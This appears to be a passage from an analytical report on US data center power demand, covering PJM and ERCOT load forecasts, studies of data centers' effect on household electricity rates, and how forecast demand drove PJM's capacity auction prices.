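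The purchase covers the gap between expected demand and supply, so a 90% smaller purchase does not mean 90% fewer data centers. Taking about 6 GW off demand nearly closes a gap of 6.8 GW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that state advocates and PJM's market monitor want PJM to go further and cut data centers from the forecast before its next capacity auction. PJM will publish its next forecast in January 2027.

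### What PJM's meters showed

In May, PJM (2026) published a comparison of its January 2025 forecast with the large load that utilities metered at the July 2025 peak. Four zones had readings it could publish:

| Zone | Forecast | Metered | Metered vs. forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and other states) | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
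| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
| **Four zones together** | **7,566 MW** | **8,167 MW** | **+8%** |

Large customers drew more power than PJM had forecast, the opposite of what skeptics would predict. But this was an easy test because PJM made the forecast about six months ahead, when nearly all of these data centers were already open or close to it. The result shows that PJM can judge how fast existing sites fill up, but it has little bearing on whether a project planned for 2030 will be built. The same January 2025 forecast had large load more than quadrupling to 33 GW by 2030, which can't be checked yet.

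The readings also come from the places that have had data centers the longest. PJM expects about a quarter of its 2030 large load in zones for which it published no readings, and several of those zones submitted their first large-load request this year.

### What happened when requests began to cost money

The utility AEP Ohio serves the Columbus area, one of the fastest-growing data center markets. *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, RMI) reports that in 2024 the utility had 30,000 MW of data center requests, enough to more than triple its peak load. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff just for data centers. New data centers larger than 25 MW have to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less, and have to show that they can afford to. AEP Ohio then reported that requests had fallen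 to about 13,000 MW.

This comes close to a natural experiment. The utility and its territory stayed the same, while the price of remaining on the list changed. Forecasts of AI demand were rising nationally in the same months, so a general loss of interest can't explain the drop. The drop suggests that more than half of the requested load came from developers who were unwilling or unable to commit to it.

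Requests fell by more than half, but the lost requests were not necessarily fictitious. Some developers may have had real plans but weak finances. Others may have moved to a state with easier terms, or kept the project and asked for less power, since the minimum payment penalizes anyone who reserves too much. Nobody knows yet how much of the remaining 13 GW will be built. That 13 GW is more than seven times the large load metered in July 2025 across the whole American Electric Power zone, which includes Ohio and several other states.

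The lost requests affected the forecast less than their size suggests. AEP Ohio counts only customers with signed agreements. Six months after the tariff, PJM lowered its forecast of the 2031 peak for the American Electric Power zone by 3.7 GW, or 10%, although requests in Ohio alone had fallen by 17 GW. Growth elsewhere in the zone may have offset part of the effect, but the comparison still supports NERC's claim that planners already leave out much of what developers request.

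Exelon, which owns Commonwealth Edison and other utilities in PJM, also lost requests that it had already judged likely. In July 2026 it cut the data center load that it rates "high probability" by 40%, to 11 GW, which implies an earlier figure of about 18 GW. Its chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, credited agreements that weed out speculative projects by making customers commit to transmission service (Howland 2026, *Exelon 'high probability' data center load falls 40%*).

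Screens like these work inside one utility or one grid, so they can miss a developer who applies in both Texas and Ohio. The remaining duplicates matter most in national totals such as NERC's, which add up regional forecasts. They may account for part of the 25 GW by which Grid Strategies thinks utilities overstate data center growth, but duplicates can't be separated from other causes in its comparison with market analysts' reports. Among those other causes, Grid Strategies lists that utilities may misjudge which projects get finished, how much power they will need and when, and whether the equipment will be available.

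### Evidence that the demand is arriving

Some forecasts have turned out too low. In June 2025 the market research firm 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expected US data centers to need 58 GW from the grid by the end of the year. It counted 64.4 GW at the end of 2025, 11% more than it had forecast and 25% more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The firm then raised its forecast for 2030 from 117 to 183 GW. The 2025 forecast and count are reasonably comparable, since both come from the same firm and cover the same kinds of site, including cryptocurrency mines.

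451 Research's 64.4 GW, however, looks closer to the power that operators have arranged to receive than to what they use. If it were the average draw, data centers would have used about 564 TWh in a year, more than twice the Berkeley estimate for 2025. State figures show a similar gap. 451 Research expects Virginia's data centers to need 16.6 GW in 2026 after growth of 27.7%, which implies 13 GW in 2025. PJM's meters recorded 5.6 GW of large load in July 2025 in the Dominion zone, which contains most of those data centers. The firm's numbers imply 9.9 GW for Texas in 2025, while ERCOT counted 5.9 GW in operation in April 2026, excluding sites under 75 MW. The 64.4 GW is good evidence that the industry secured more capacity than expected in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much electricity power plants will have to produce.

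Chris Taylor, whose company GridStor develops battery storage and hopes to sell to data centers, told S&P Global that he would bet on less than the firm's 2030 estimate. But he called even the lowest estimates "a shockingly large number."

Texas also has many projects close to opening. When ERCOT stopped approving connections in August, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines had finished every other step. Their combined planned peak within five years is 6.6 GW, more than all the large load running in April. Statewide electricity demand is also rising. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) quotes the EIA's finding that average load in one August week was 6% above the previous weekly record, set in 2023. The EIA attributes the record to persistent heat, so it is weak evidence about data centers. Ascend, which sells forecasts, expects a Texas peak of 120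 GW in 2030, while ERCOT's preliminary forecast for that year was 320 GW.

Jefferies' explanation, that projects are delayed, not cancelled, also fits some of the cuts. A developer who cannot get a transformer until 2029 has no reason to sign for power in 2027. Other projects may have left utilities' lists because their operators decided to generate their own power.

### What would settle the completion rate

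Estimates of how many projects succeed run from about 1% to 55%, mainly because each one starts counting at a different stage.

| Measure | Rate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas load in operation as a share of all requests, April 2026 | 1.3% | Most requests are for later years |
| Data centers built per request, from the former Google director's remark | 10–20% | One person's judgment |
| Power plant projects that asked to connect in 2000–2018 and ran by 2023 | 19% | Power plants, not data centers |
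| AEP Ohio's requested load that remained after the tariff | about 43% | Not yet built |
| Uncontracted Texas load due in 2024 and in service by February 2025 | 55.4% | A utility officer had already vouched for it |

To calculate a useful completion rate, a utility would track all the requests filed in one year, such as 2023. For each request, it would record the megawatts requested, the promised opening date, the date of any contract, and the metered peak one, two and three years after opening. Analysts could then distinguish cancelled projects from late ones, and measure separately what share gets built and how much of its connection a finished site uses. ERCOT has gathered some of this data. The option that Texas regulators did not choose in June was based on how many computing projects from a 2025 survey had connected by March 2026. Publishing that result by contract status would be a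 start.

This kind of record is most needed for contracted load. ERCOT's planners counted all of it in 2025 and PJM relies on it for the next three years, but neither has shown how much contracted load arrives on time. PJM could also repeat its May comparison with older forecasts, checking its 2023 forecast for summer 2026 against metered load. It could also collect readings from the zones that have none. To find duplicate requests, grid operators would need a shared identifier for each project that they could match across state lines, such as the parcel of land and the company behind it.

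In August ERCOT listed 23 large projects in Texas, totaling 8.8 GW, that could connect in the first half of 2027 if they pass the audit and a stability study. They are among the most advanced requests in the state, so if many miss their dates, the discounts on less advanced projects are probably too small.

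## Whether data centers had raised household rates by 2024

Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, so any effect on other customers should already show in past rates. Since late 2025, economists have published several estimates of that effect, mostly for years up to 2024. One team concludes that data centers lowered household rates by several percent, and another that they raised them by about 2%. The teams compared different places, customers and kinds of change, which explains much of the disagreement. Either effect would be smaller than several other causes of rising rates.

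### What else raised rates

The average US electricity price rose 23% between 2019 and 2024, about as much as general inflation, according to the Berkeley Lab study *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 of the 48 contiguous states and rose in 17, with the steepest rises on the West Coast and in the Northeast.

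California's price rose 6.2 cents per kWh after inflation, more than twice the increase in any other state. Wildfires were the main reason. Between 2019 and 2023, the state allowed its three large investor-owned utilities to collect $27 billion for wildfire costs, such as protecting lines and insuring against liability. These costs grew from 1.7% of the utilities' revenue in 2019 to 17%, or about 4 cents per kWh, by June 2024. The average American household pays about 16.6 cents per kWh in total.

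Storms also raised household electricity bills in Florida and Maine. After the 2024 hurricanes, Florida regulators approved temporary increases of 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kWh for residential customers of three utilities. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that recovery from the 2024 winter storms costs the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month.

Natural gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Wiser and colleagues estimate that this added 0.9 cents per kWh to electricity prices between 2021 and 2023 in the ten states most exposed to gas, though gas prices eased in 2024. State mandates to buy renewable energy added about 0.4 cents per kWh in states that needed new supply to meet them. Wind and solar farms built without a mandate had no clear effect. Rooftop solar was also associated with higher prices, because its owners buy less from the grid and leave other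 customers to cover more of the fixed costs.

Utilities were also replacing old equipment as costs rose. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that 70% of US power transformers are at least 25 years old and that copper costs about 50% more than in 2016. A study that compares places with and without data centers has to separate their effect from all these other factors.

### States where demand grew

Wiser and colleagues compared the change in each state's average price from 2019 to 2024 with eight possible causes, including growth in total electricity sales. Other things equal, a state whose sales grew 10% more than another's had a price change about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, or about 5% of a 13-cent price. Much of the recent spending went to replacing existing lines, so states with growing sales could spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

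The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Wiser and colleagues repeated the analysis with residential prices alone. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favor large customers. The analysis also covers all growth in demand, not only data centers, although according to the laboratory's later slides in ESIG's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), states with many data centers do not appear to change the pattern.

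The pattern also does not prove that growth lowers prices. If developers choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, data centers and low prices will go together even if data centers push prices up. This selection bias could also work the other way, if developers pay more to build where a utility can connect them quickly.

### The 1947 highway plan as a test

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, try to remove selection bias with instrumental variables. This method requires a factor, the instrument, that influences how many data centers a state has but has no other connection to its electricity rates. They use the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan assigned to each state. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along these highways, and data centers tend to open near the cable. Neither data centers nor today's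 rates could have influenced a plan made in 1947.

Take two states with the same population and economy, and suppose that the plan gave one of them more highway. That state now has 50% more data center capacity, and its household rates are 2% lower. The method attributes the 2% to the extra capacity, which works out at 0.4% for every 10%. (The numbers are invented, but the answer is close to the one in the study.)

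Watten and colleagues use data from 2015 to 2024 for the 48 contiguous states. Data centers added 21.3 GW of capacity in that time, not counting cryptocurrency mines. Highways also bring people and business, which could affect rates, so the team holds each state's population and economic output constant. They find that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowers residential rates by about 0.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.2%). They calculate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6%.

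That 6% is probably too high. It comes from applying the estimate for 2015–2024 to growth in 2019–2024, but when Watten and colleagues use only the later years, their estimate is half as large. With that smaller estimate, the cut is about 3%, or around $50 a year on the average bill.

There are also reasons to doubt the instrument:

- **It is weak.** Economists measure how well an instrument predicts the thing it stands in for with an F statistic, and usually want at least 10. This one is 7.9 for the full period, though 21.6 for 2019–2024. Watten and colleagues use a test that remains valid with a weak instrument, and it still rules out a price increase. But that test assumes that highways affect rates only through data centers. If highways also have a small separate effect on rates, a weak instrument magnifies the error.
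- **Highways may have such an effect.** A state with more planned highway usually has more land, and land affects the cost of power lines and wind farms. Holding population and economic output constant does not remove this.
- **It leaves few states to compare.** The highway plan never changes, so Watten and colleagues cannot track the effect within one state over time. They compare states within 16 regions instead. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each a region of their own and contribute almost nothing to the estimate, although Texas has more data centers than any state but Virginia. Virginia itself is compared only with the Carolinas.

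The size of the correction is also puzzling. Without the instrument, Watten and colleagues compare each state with itself over time and find that a fivefold increase in data center capacity lowers residential rates by only about 0.5%. If developers were choosing states with low rates, removing that bias should have moved the estimate toward a price increase. Instead, the estimated decrease became about ten times as large. This could happen if developers favor states with rising rates because utilities there connect customers faster, but Watten and colleagues call that explanation speculative. The other explanation is that the instrument picks up the effect of something besides data centers.

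Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, which had already argued that new demand can lower prices. Their results are good evidence that data centers did not raise household rates much at the state level, but much weaker evidence that data centers lowered those rates.

### Places before and after a data center opens

Other researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares price changes in places where a data center opened with those in similar places where none did. If prices rose 12% in a county after its first data center opened, and 7% over the same years in similar counties without one, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. The method assumes that prices in both groups would have changed by the same percentage if no data center had opened.

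Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, use this approach and estimate that retail electricity prices rise about 5% after a data center begins operating. They could measure this only in counties where the utility's territory was local enough to isolate the effect. Most utilities serve several counties, so the 5% may not hold for them, and Yue and Zeng call the price effect harder to pin down than their other results. Data center counties also grew faster in general, with employment up about 3.5% and building permits up 16%, and this growth may have required new power lines too.

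Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, argue that the opening of a first data center is a poor test, because companies pick counties that already have good prospects. They use instruments that combine a county's distance from fiber lines, and its share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980, with the growth of data centers abroad. Between 1995 and 2020, counties where data centers grew more had larger increases in electricity prices. (The size is hard to interpret. The paper describes the price changes as approximate percentages, but its average of 0.038 over 25 years fits a rise of 3.8 cents per kWh much better than a rise of 3.8%.)

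The effect disappears when Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state. Counties with many data centers were in states where prices rose more, but prices in those counties rose no more than elsewhere in the state. That could mean utilities spread the cost across a state, or that those states had rising prices for other reasons. In a later version with a new instrument, Alvarez and colleagues again find higher prices, but only some years after data centers grow.

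In *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University linked 2,277 data centers to census data on what households in 24 states paid for electricity from 2014 to 2024. In ZIP codes where a data center opened, bills were $2.09 a month higher, on an average of $164. When he compared only ZIP codes with similar bills beforehand, the gap fell to $0.90, which was not statistically significant.

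Utilities usually charge the same rates across their territory, so ZIP codes are the wrong unit for detecting a rate increase. Garimella therefore repeated the analysis by utility territory. He estimated an increase of $0.35 a month, or a decrease of $2.00 when he gave more weight to territories with more households. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but the analysis is too imprecise to distinguish a $2.00 decrease from no change, so it would also miss a small increase.

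### Utilities' own rates and investments

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what households pay, because it studies utilities, the level at which regulators set rates. It links the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' prices, investment and regulatory decisions. Average rates rise 2.7%, and residential rates rise 2.1%, or about $37 a year on the average bill.

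The effect is concentrated in investor-owned utilities, where average rates rise 5.6%. After a data center arrives, utilities invest more in infrastructure and regulators approve a larger rate base, which fits the complaint that utilities have a reason to build. The effect is smaller where the data center helps a utility use its system more fully, as the industry's average-cost argument predicts, and larger in restructured states, where households are more exposed to wholesale prices.

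Data centers might still have arrived where utilities were about to spend more anyway. Even so, this work deserves more weight than the county studies, because its results on investment show how a data center could raise rates. The best single estimate for this period is a rate increase of about 2% for households whose utility gains a data center.

### Wholesale prices

None of these studies would fully capture an increase that affects a whole region at once. If a data center in Virginia also raises the price of power in Maryland, comparing the two states understates the effect. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but their instrument was too weak in that test to produce a useful estimate.

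Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, simulate which power plants run in each hour from 2021 to September 2025, with the cheapest running first. They then subtract data centers' estimated demand, run the simulation again, and attribute the difference in price to data centers. They estimate that existing data centers raised wholesale prices nationally by 2 to 6%.

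| Region | Increase in wholesale price, 2024–2025 | Per household per year, if fully passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia and the Carolinas | about $5 per MWh | about $53 |
| Pacific Northwest | about $4 per MWh | about $42 |
| Texas | less than $1 per MWh | less than $11 |
| California | less than $0.75 per MWh | less than $8 |

The last column is for a household that uses 29 kWh a day. Most households in Virginia would pay less than the table shows, because their utilities own plants and charge what those plants cost to run instead of the market price.

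Kay and colleagues attribute the small effect in Texas to the state's rapid construction of new power plants. Their model holds the power supply fixed, so it leaves out plants that companies built because they expected data centers. That omission probably leads the model to overstate the increase. The model also leaves out the cost of new lines and plants, which could push household rates either way. Because nobody knows how hard the data centers were running, the team assumed several levels of use.

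### How results of opposite sign can both be right

| Study | Places and years | What changes | Price measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 48 states, 2019–2024 | Total demand, up 10% | Average of all customers | −0.6 cents per kWh; not significant for households |
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Data center capacity, up 10% | Residential | −0.4% |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with local utilities | First data center opens | Retail | +5% |
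| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, 1995–2020 | Data center revenue grows | Average of all customers | Higher; no effect within states |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | Utility territories in 24 states, 2014–2024 | Data centers open | Household bills | −$2.00 to +$0.35 a month; not significant |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Data center arrives | Average; residential | +2.7%; +2.1% |
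| Kay and colleagues | Regions, 2021–2025 | Existing data centers removed | Wholesale | +2 to +6% |

A data center can raise rates at one utility and lower them at another. Suppose a state has two utilities that share the cost of transmission according to how much power each one uses. A data center opens in the territory of the smaller utility, which serves 20% of the state's households. That utility's rates rise 2% because it has to build infrastructure to serve the data center, while the larger utility's rates fall 1% because it now pays a smaller share of the transmission bill. The average household in the state pays 0.4% less, so a study of states would find a decrease, while a study comparing the two utilities would find a 3% increase.

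A utility builds for a data center's full demand, but the building fills up over several years. Studies of data center openings pick up more of the early years, and studies of total capacity pick up more of the later ones. In the earlier example of a utility that builds for 2 TWh of new demand, everyone's price rises from 12 cents to about 12.3 when half of that demand has arrived, then falls to 11.5 when all of it has. Watten and colleagues think the savings take time to appear, because they find no effect when they look only at changes from one year to the next. But price increases also appear late in the later version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper and in some of Garimella's ZIP code results. Rate cases are slow, so a cost can take years to reach a bill. The data don't yet show whether early increases reverse.

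Studies can also miss differences in size. A study of data center openings counts a small server building and a 500 MW campus as the same event. A study of percentage growth treats a state that goes from 10 to 20 MW like one that goes from 1 to 2 GW, though only the second is likely to need new power plants.

If a data center pays less per kWh than other customers, the average price across all customers falls even when no household saves anything. This may partly explain why Wiser and colleagues find a strong effect on average prices and a weak one on residential prices. It cannot explain the increase Meeks and colleagues find, because a customer on a low rate would have lowered the average they measured.

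Watten and colleagues include only households that buy both power and delivery from one company. These households account for 93% of residential sales, but the other 7% are in restructured states, where Meeks and colleagues find larger increases.

These differences could explain why studies find a small decrease across states but a small increase at the utilities where data centers open. No team has yet tested this by running both kinds of comparison on the same data. One of the results could also be wrong, and the highway estimate is the more fragile of the two.

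Some industry reviews draw a stronger conclusion from the same record. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an E3 report that the Data Center Coalition paid for and reviewed, examined 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The report came out in May, before Meeks and colleagues published. It concedes that only a few studies exist and that many of them show correlation, not cause. Even without a subsidy, a data center can raise everyone's rates if new supply is expensive.

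### The record stops before the large capacity charges

Nearly all of these studies end in 2024. In June 2025, PJM's customers began paying more than nine times the previous year's price for power plant capacity, partly because of forecasts of data center demand. Kay and colleagues include part of 2025 but model only energy prices, not capacity prices.

Nationally, residential rates rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after five years of roughly matching it, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, who attribute the change to several regional causes and not to demand growth alone. Berkeley Lab reported in 2025 that demand growth tended to reduce prices, but its July 2026 update, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers*, refers to "varied impacts." The consultancy Brattle, which worked on the update, calls the relationship between demand growth and prices "mixed and uncertain"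 in *Electricity Price Trends* (2026).

Analysts with different clients agree that PJM is the exception to the national pattern. DeCourcey and Saraswat of Charles River Associates, writing for the investor-owned utilities' trade group, found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates except in parts of PJM. The research firm Rhodium Group reports that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centers have already raised prices in PJM and strained the supply of grid equipment.

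Even outside PJM, data centers' past effect on rates may not predict their future effect. Most of the data centers in Garimella's sample predate the AI boom and are much smaller than those now planned. Watten and colleagues warn that equipment shortages or lower demand than forecast could reverse the effect they found.

### Data that would settle the question

The main gap is that federal statistics do not separate data centers from other customers. Utilities report them as commercial or industrial, depending on the state, and some change the classification over time. If each utility reported its yearly sales to data centers and the revenue from them, researchers could calculate what everyone else paid, avoiding the problem with average prices. They could also compare each data center's size with its utility's.

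Researchers could then rerun the existing studies on the same utilities and years, once using the first data center opening and once using total data center demand. If rates rise at first and fall as the data centers fill up, the two groups of studies are measuring different stages of the same process. If the increases last, the savings that Watten and colleagues report probably come from their instrument.

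Household rates from 2025 and 2026 offer a sharper test because some utilities in PJM buy most of their capacity at the auction price, while others own their plants and are largely protected from it. Comparing rates at the two kinds of utility before and after June 2025 would show how much of the higher capacity price reached households. Data center forecasts account for only part of that price, so researchers would still have to estimate their share.

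## How forecast demand raises prices in wholesale and capacity markets

PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025, but PJM had set that price at an auction eleven months earlier. PJM buys capacity at the auction to meet forecast demand, so a data center can raise the price before it is built.

### How the auction works

PJM normally holds a capacity auction three years before each "delivery year," which starts in June, but it held the 2028/29 auction in July 2026, only 23 months ahead. The steps below use figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

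1. **Forecast the peak.** PJM expected a peak of about 166 GW.
2. **Add a reserve.** PJM added 20%, enough to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. That makes 199 GW of power plants.
3. **Allow for plants that fail.** PJM credits each plant only with what it can probably deliver when the grid is under most strain, on average about 78% of full output. The target was therefore 156 GW of credited capacity.
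4. **Take the cheapest offers.** Plant owners, and customers willing to cut their use in an emergency, name a price per megawatt per day. As in the energy market, the last offer that PJM needs sets the price for all of them.
5. **Charge everyone.** The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay that price for their customers' share of the peak, and pass it on.

At these ratios, each gigawatt added to the forecast raises PJM's capacity target by 0.94 GW. The target is a sloping curve, so PJM buys a little more when capacity is cheap and a little less when it is expensive.

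A hypothetical market shows why a modest change in forecast demand matters so much. Plant owners offer 96 GW at $30 per megawatt-day, another 3 GW at $100 and another 3 GW at $270. Existing customers need 95 GW, including reserves.

| Forecast data center demand | Capacity bought | Price per MW-day | Existing customers pay per year | Data centers pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 GW | $30 | $1.0 billion | – |
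| 3 GW | 98 GW | $100 | $3.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 5 GW | 100 GW | $270 | $9.4 billion | $0.5 billion |

The 5 GW adds 5% to demand and multiplies the price by nine. Existing customers pay $8.3 billion more, although the data centers pay the same price per megawatt as everyone else. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of the first 96 GW, who would have run their plants for $30. If the data centers never open, the other customers also have to cover the data centers' $0.5 billion share, unless PJM can resell the surplus.

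### Prices since 2024

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve margin bought | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

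The 2024/25 price was unusually low, which makes the jump look larger. Capacity cost $164.77 for 2018/19 and $140 for 2021/22, so the latest price is about twice the 2018/19 price.

The last three prices all hit a cap. After the first jump, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC, and he and PJM agreed on a maximum of about $325 and a minimum of about $175. In April 2026 FERC extended both limits for two more auctions, through 2029/30. PJM had argued that capped prices would still be high enough to keep existing plants open, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

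A PJM simulation put the 2027/28 price at $529.80 without the cap, according to the power supplier NRG's *PJM BRA Results Dec 2025* (2025). The market monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions.

A price cap does not add power plants, and PJM warns that it can discourage investment. In its last two auctions, PJM bought nearly all the capacity on offer and still fell short of its target, by 6.5 GW and then 6.8 GW. PJM says the shortfall will not necessarily leave customers without power, though it means smaller reserves and more risk.

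### The market monitor's rerun without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning the auction with the actual offers but without data center demand in the forecast. It attributes the difference in total cost to data centers. The figures for the first three auctions come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and those for the fourth come from an email that the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, sent to Utility Dive.

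| Delivery year | Total cost | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| **Four auctions** | **$63.6 billion** | **$29.4 billion** | **46%** |

Data centers' share has fallen mainly because the cap limits the actual price but does not affect the lower price in the monitor's rerun without data centers. The monitor estimates that the uncapped cost for 2027/28 would be $26.3 billion. The rerun implies a cost of about $9.9 billion, so data centers would account for 62% of the uncapped total, about the same share as in the first auction.

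Most of the cost is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. The monitor attributes $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to unbuilt data centers, Utility Dive reported in January. For the first three auctions together, the monitor attributes $21.3 billion to forecast demand above what existing data centers were using.

These figures depend on which data centers the monitor removes first. If 3 of the 5 GW in the invented market are already running and 2 GW are only planned, removing the planned 2 GW cuts the total cost from $9.9 billion to $3.6 billion. Removing the running 3 GW instead cuts it to $3.5 billion. Either group seems to cause about 70% of the extra cost, because the price falls steeply when either is removed. The monitor's result is good evidence that PJM's customers would have paid far less without the speculative part of the forecast, but it doesn't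 show that existing data centers cost other customers almost nothing.

The $29.4 billion also includes what data centers pay for capacity. In January 2025, PJM forecast that large loads would make up about 11% of peak demand in 2028. If they pay 11% of the $16.4 billion for 2028/29, or $1.8 billion, the extra cost to everyone else is about $4.5 billion, not $6.3 billion.

### What else raised capacity prices

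E3 analyzed the first jump, from $28.92 to $269.92, for the report that the Data Center Coalition paid for. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to demand growth, mostly from data centers, and the other half to changes in market rules and power plant retirements.

This estimate is compatible with the monitor's 63% because the two use different baselines. The monitor compares the 2025/26 auction with a hypothetical one that has no data centers, not even those that had been running for years. E3 compares it with the previous auction, whose forecast already included many of them. E3's sponsor would prefer a low estimate, but demand growth is the largest single cause even by E3's figure.

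Consumer advocates have also blamed the auction's rules. In 2024 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel and its counterparts in other states wrote to PJM's board about several flaws, including its failure to count two Maryland plants, Brandon Shores and H.A. Wagner, that had to stay open past their planned closing dates to keep the grid reliable. The Maryland office estimated that this cost customers up to $5 billion, according to *Energy Bills Likely to Tick up Again in 2026*, a local news report. Together, that and the monitor's $9.3 billion would account for nearly all of the $14.7 billion, leaving almost nothing for the capacity the region would have needed anyway. The two estimates must overlap, because supply was so tight that either counting the plants or removing the data centers would have lowered the price sharply. PJM has since changed the rule, so the old rule cannot explain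 the latest prices.

PJM also changed how it credits plants in 2025/26. It used to discount each plant by its usual rate of breakdowns, and now it estimates what the plant would deliver when the grid is most at risk. Beer and colleagues list the lower credit for fossil-fuel plants among the causes of higher prices. Part of the effect on prices cancels out because PJM restates its capacity target in the same units. If every plant lost 10% of its credit, the target would fall 10% too.

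PJM's reserve target rose from 17.7% for 2024/25 to 20% for 2027/28, which added to the shortfall. On a 166 GW peak, the extra 2.3 points require 3.8 GW of plants, less than the shortfall of 8.7 GW at full output in July 2026. PJM would have been short even with the old target.

The monitor's rerun also assumes that the same plants would have made the same offers without data centers. In practice, lower prices would have led some owners to close old plants, so the price would have been higher than in the rerun. The $29.4 billion is therefore probably too high, though nobody has estimated by how much.

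New plants matter less to this objection than one might expect, because high prices have attracted few of them. In July 2026 PJM bought 525 MW of capacity from new plants and upgrades, about 0.4% of the total, and the auction before that attracted 774 MW. New Jersey's utility regulator examined why in an August 2026 study that the state legislature had ordered. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, give several reasons:

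- Developers struggle to get sites, permits and equipment, and worldwide demand for turbines has made gas plants much more expensive.
- The auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant needs decades to pay for itself.
- PJM is considering major changes to the auction, so developers do not know what rules will apply when their plant opens.
- Developers do not know how much data center demand will arrive.

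The last reason means that an unreliable forecast can raise prices both by adding demand to the auction and by discouraging construction of the plants that would meet it. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices alone, however high, will not bring in enough capacity. They call data centers the main cause of the current risk to supply.

### How much reaches a household bill

In 2025, capacity made up 15.8% of the wholesale cost of power in PJM, compared with 59.6% for energy and 22.4% for transmission. The cost of capacity, averaged over all the electricity customers used, rose from about $3.60 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $13.10 in 2025. That adds about $100 a year for a household that uses 29 kWh a day, though the new price applied for only seven months of 2025.

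Wholesale power costs rose by $27.15 per megawatt-hour that year, mainly because of energy rather than capacity. Energy accounted for $16.69 of the increase, and most of that came from fuel.

The $16.4 billion cost for 2028/29 comes to about 2.2 cents per kWh at 2025 consumption, or about 13% of an average American rate of 16.6 cents. By the calculation above, data centers would account for about 0.7 cents of this for other customers, or roughly $70 a year for the same household. A household that uses most of its power on summer evenings would pay more, because PJM charges for capacity based on use at the peak.

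These figures assume that households pay the full auction price, but many do not. Utilities that own plants can leave the auction if they show that they have enough capacity, and in July they covered 10.9 GW this way. Others both buy and sell in the auction. At $325, a utility that needs 1,000 MW and owns plants credited with 800 MW would pay $119 million a year for capacity and earn $95 million, so its customers would pay a net $24 million. They would also pay for the plants, but that cost does not change with the auction price. Long-term fixed-price contracts have a similar effect.

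New Jersey's utilities no longer own power plants, and Lahvis and colleagues describe the state's customers as "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's markets. Average bills there rose 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. Utility Dive reported that Maryland's consumer advocate estimated the 2025/26 auction would raise bills by 2 to 24%, depending on location. *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, which covers the 2026/27 auction, reports the advocate's objection that Maryland households were paying for data centers mostly outside the state.

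### The backstop procurement

PJM's rules require an emergency purchase of capacity if three auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point short of the reserve target. After two such auctions, PJM decided not to wait for a third. Its plan, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, was to buy up to 6,831 MW, the July shortfall, from new power plants under contracts of up to 15 years.

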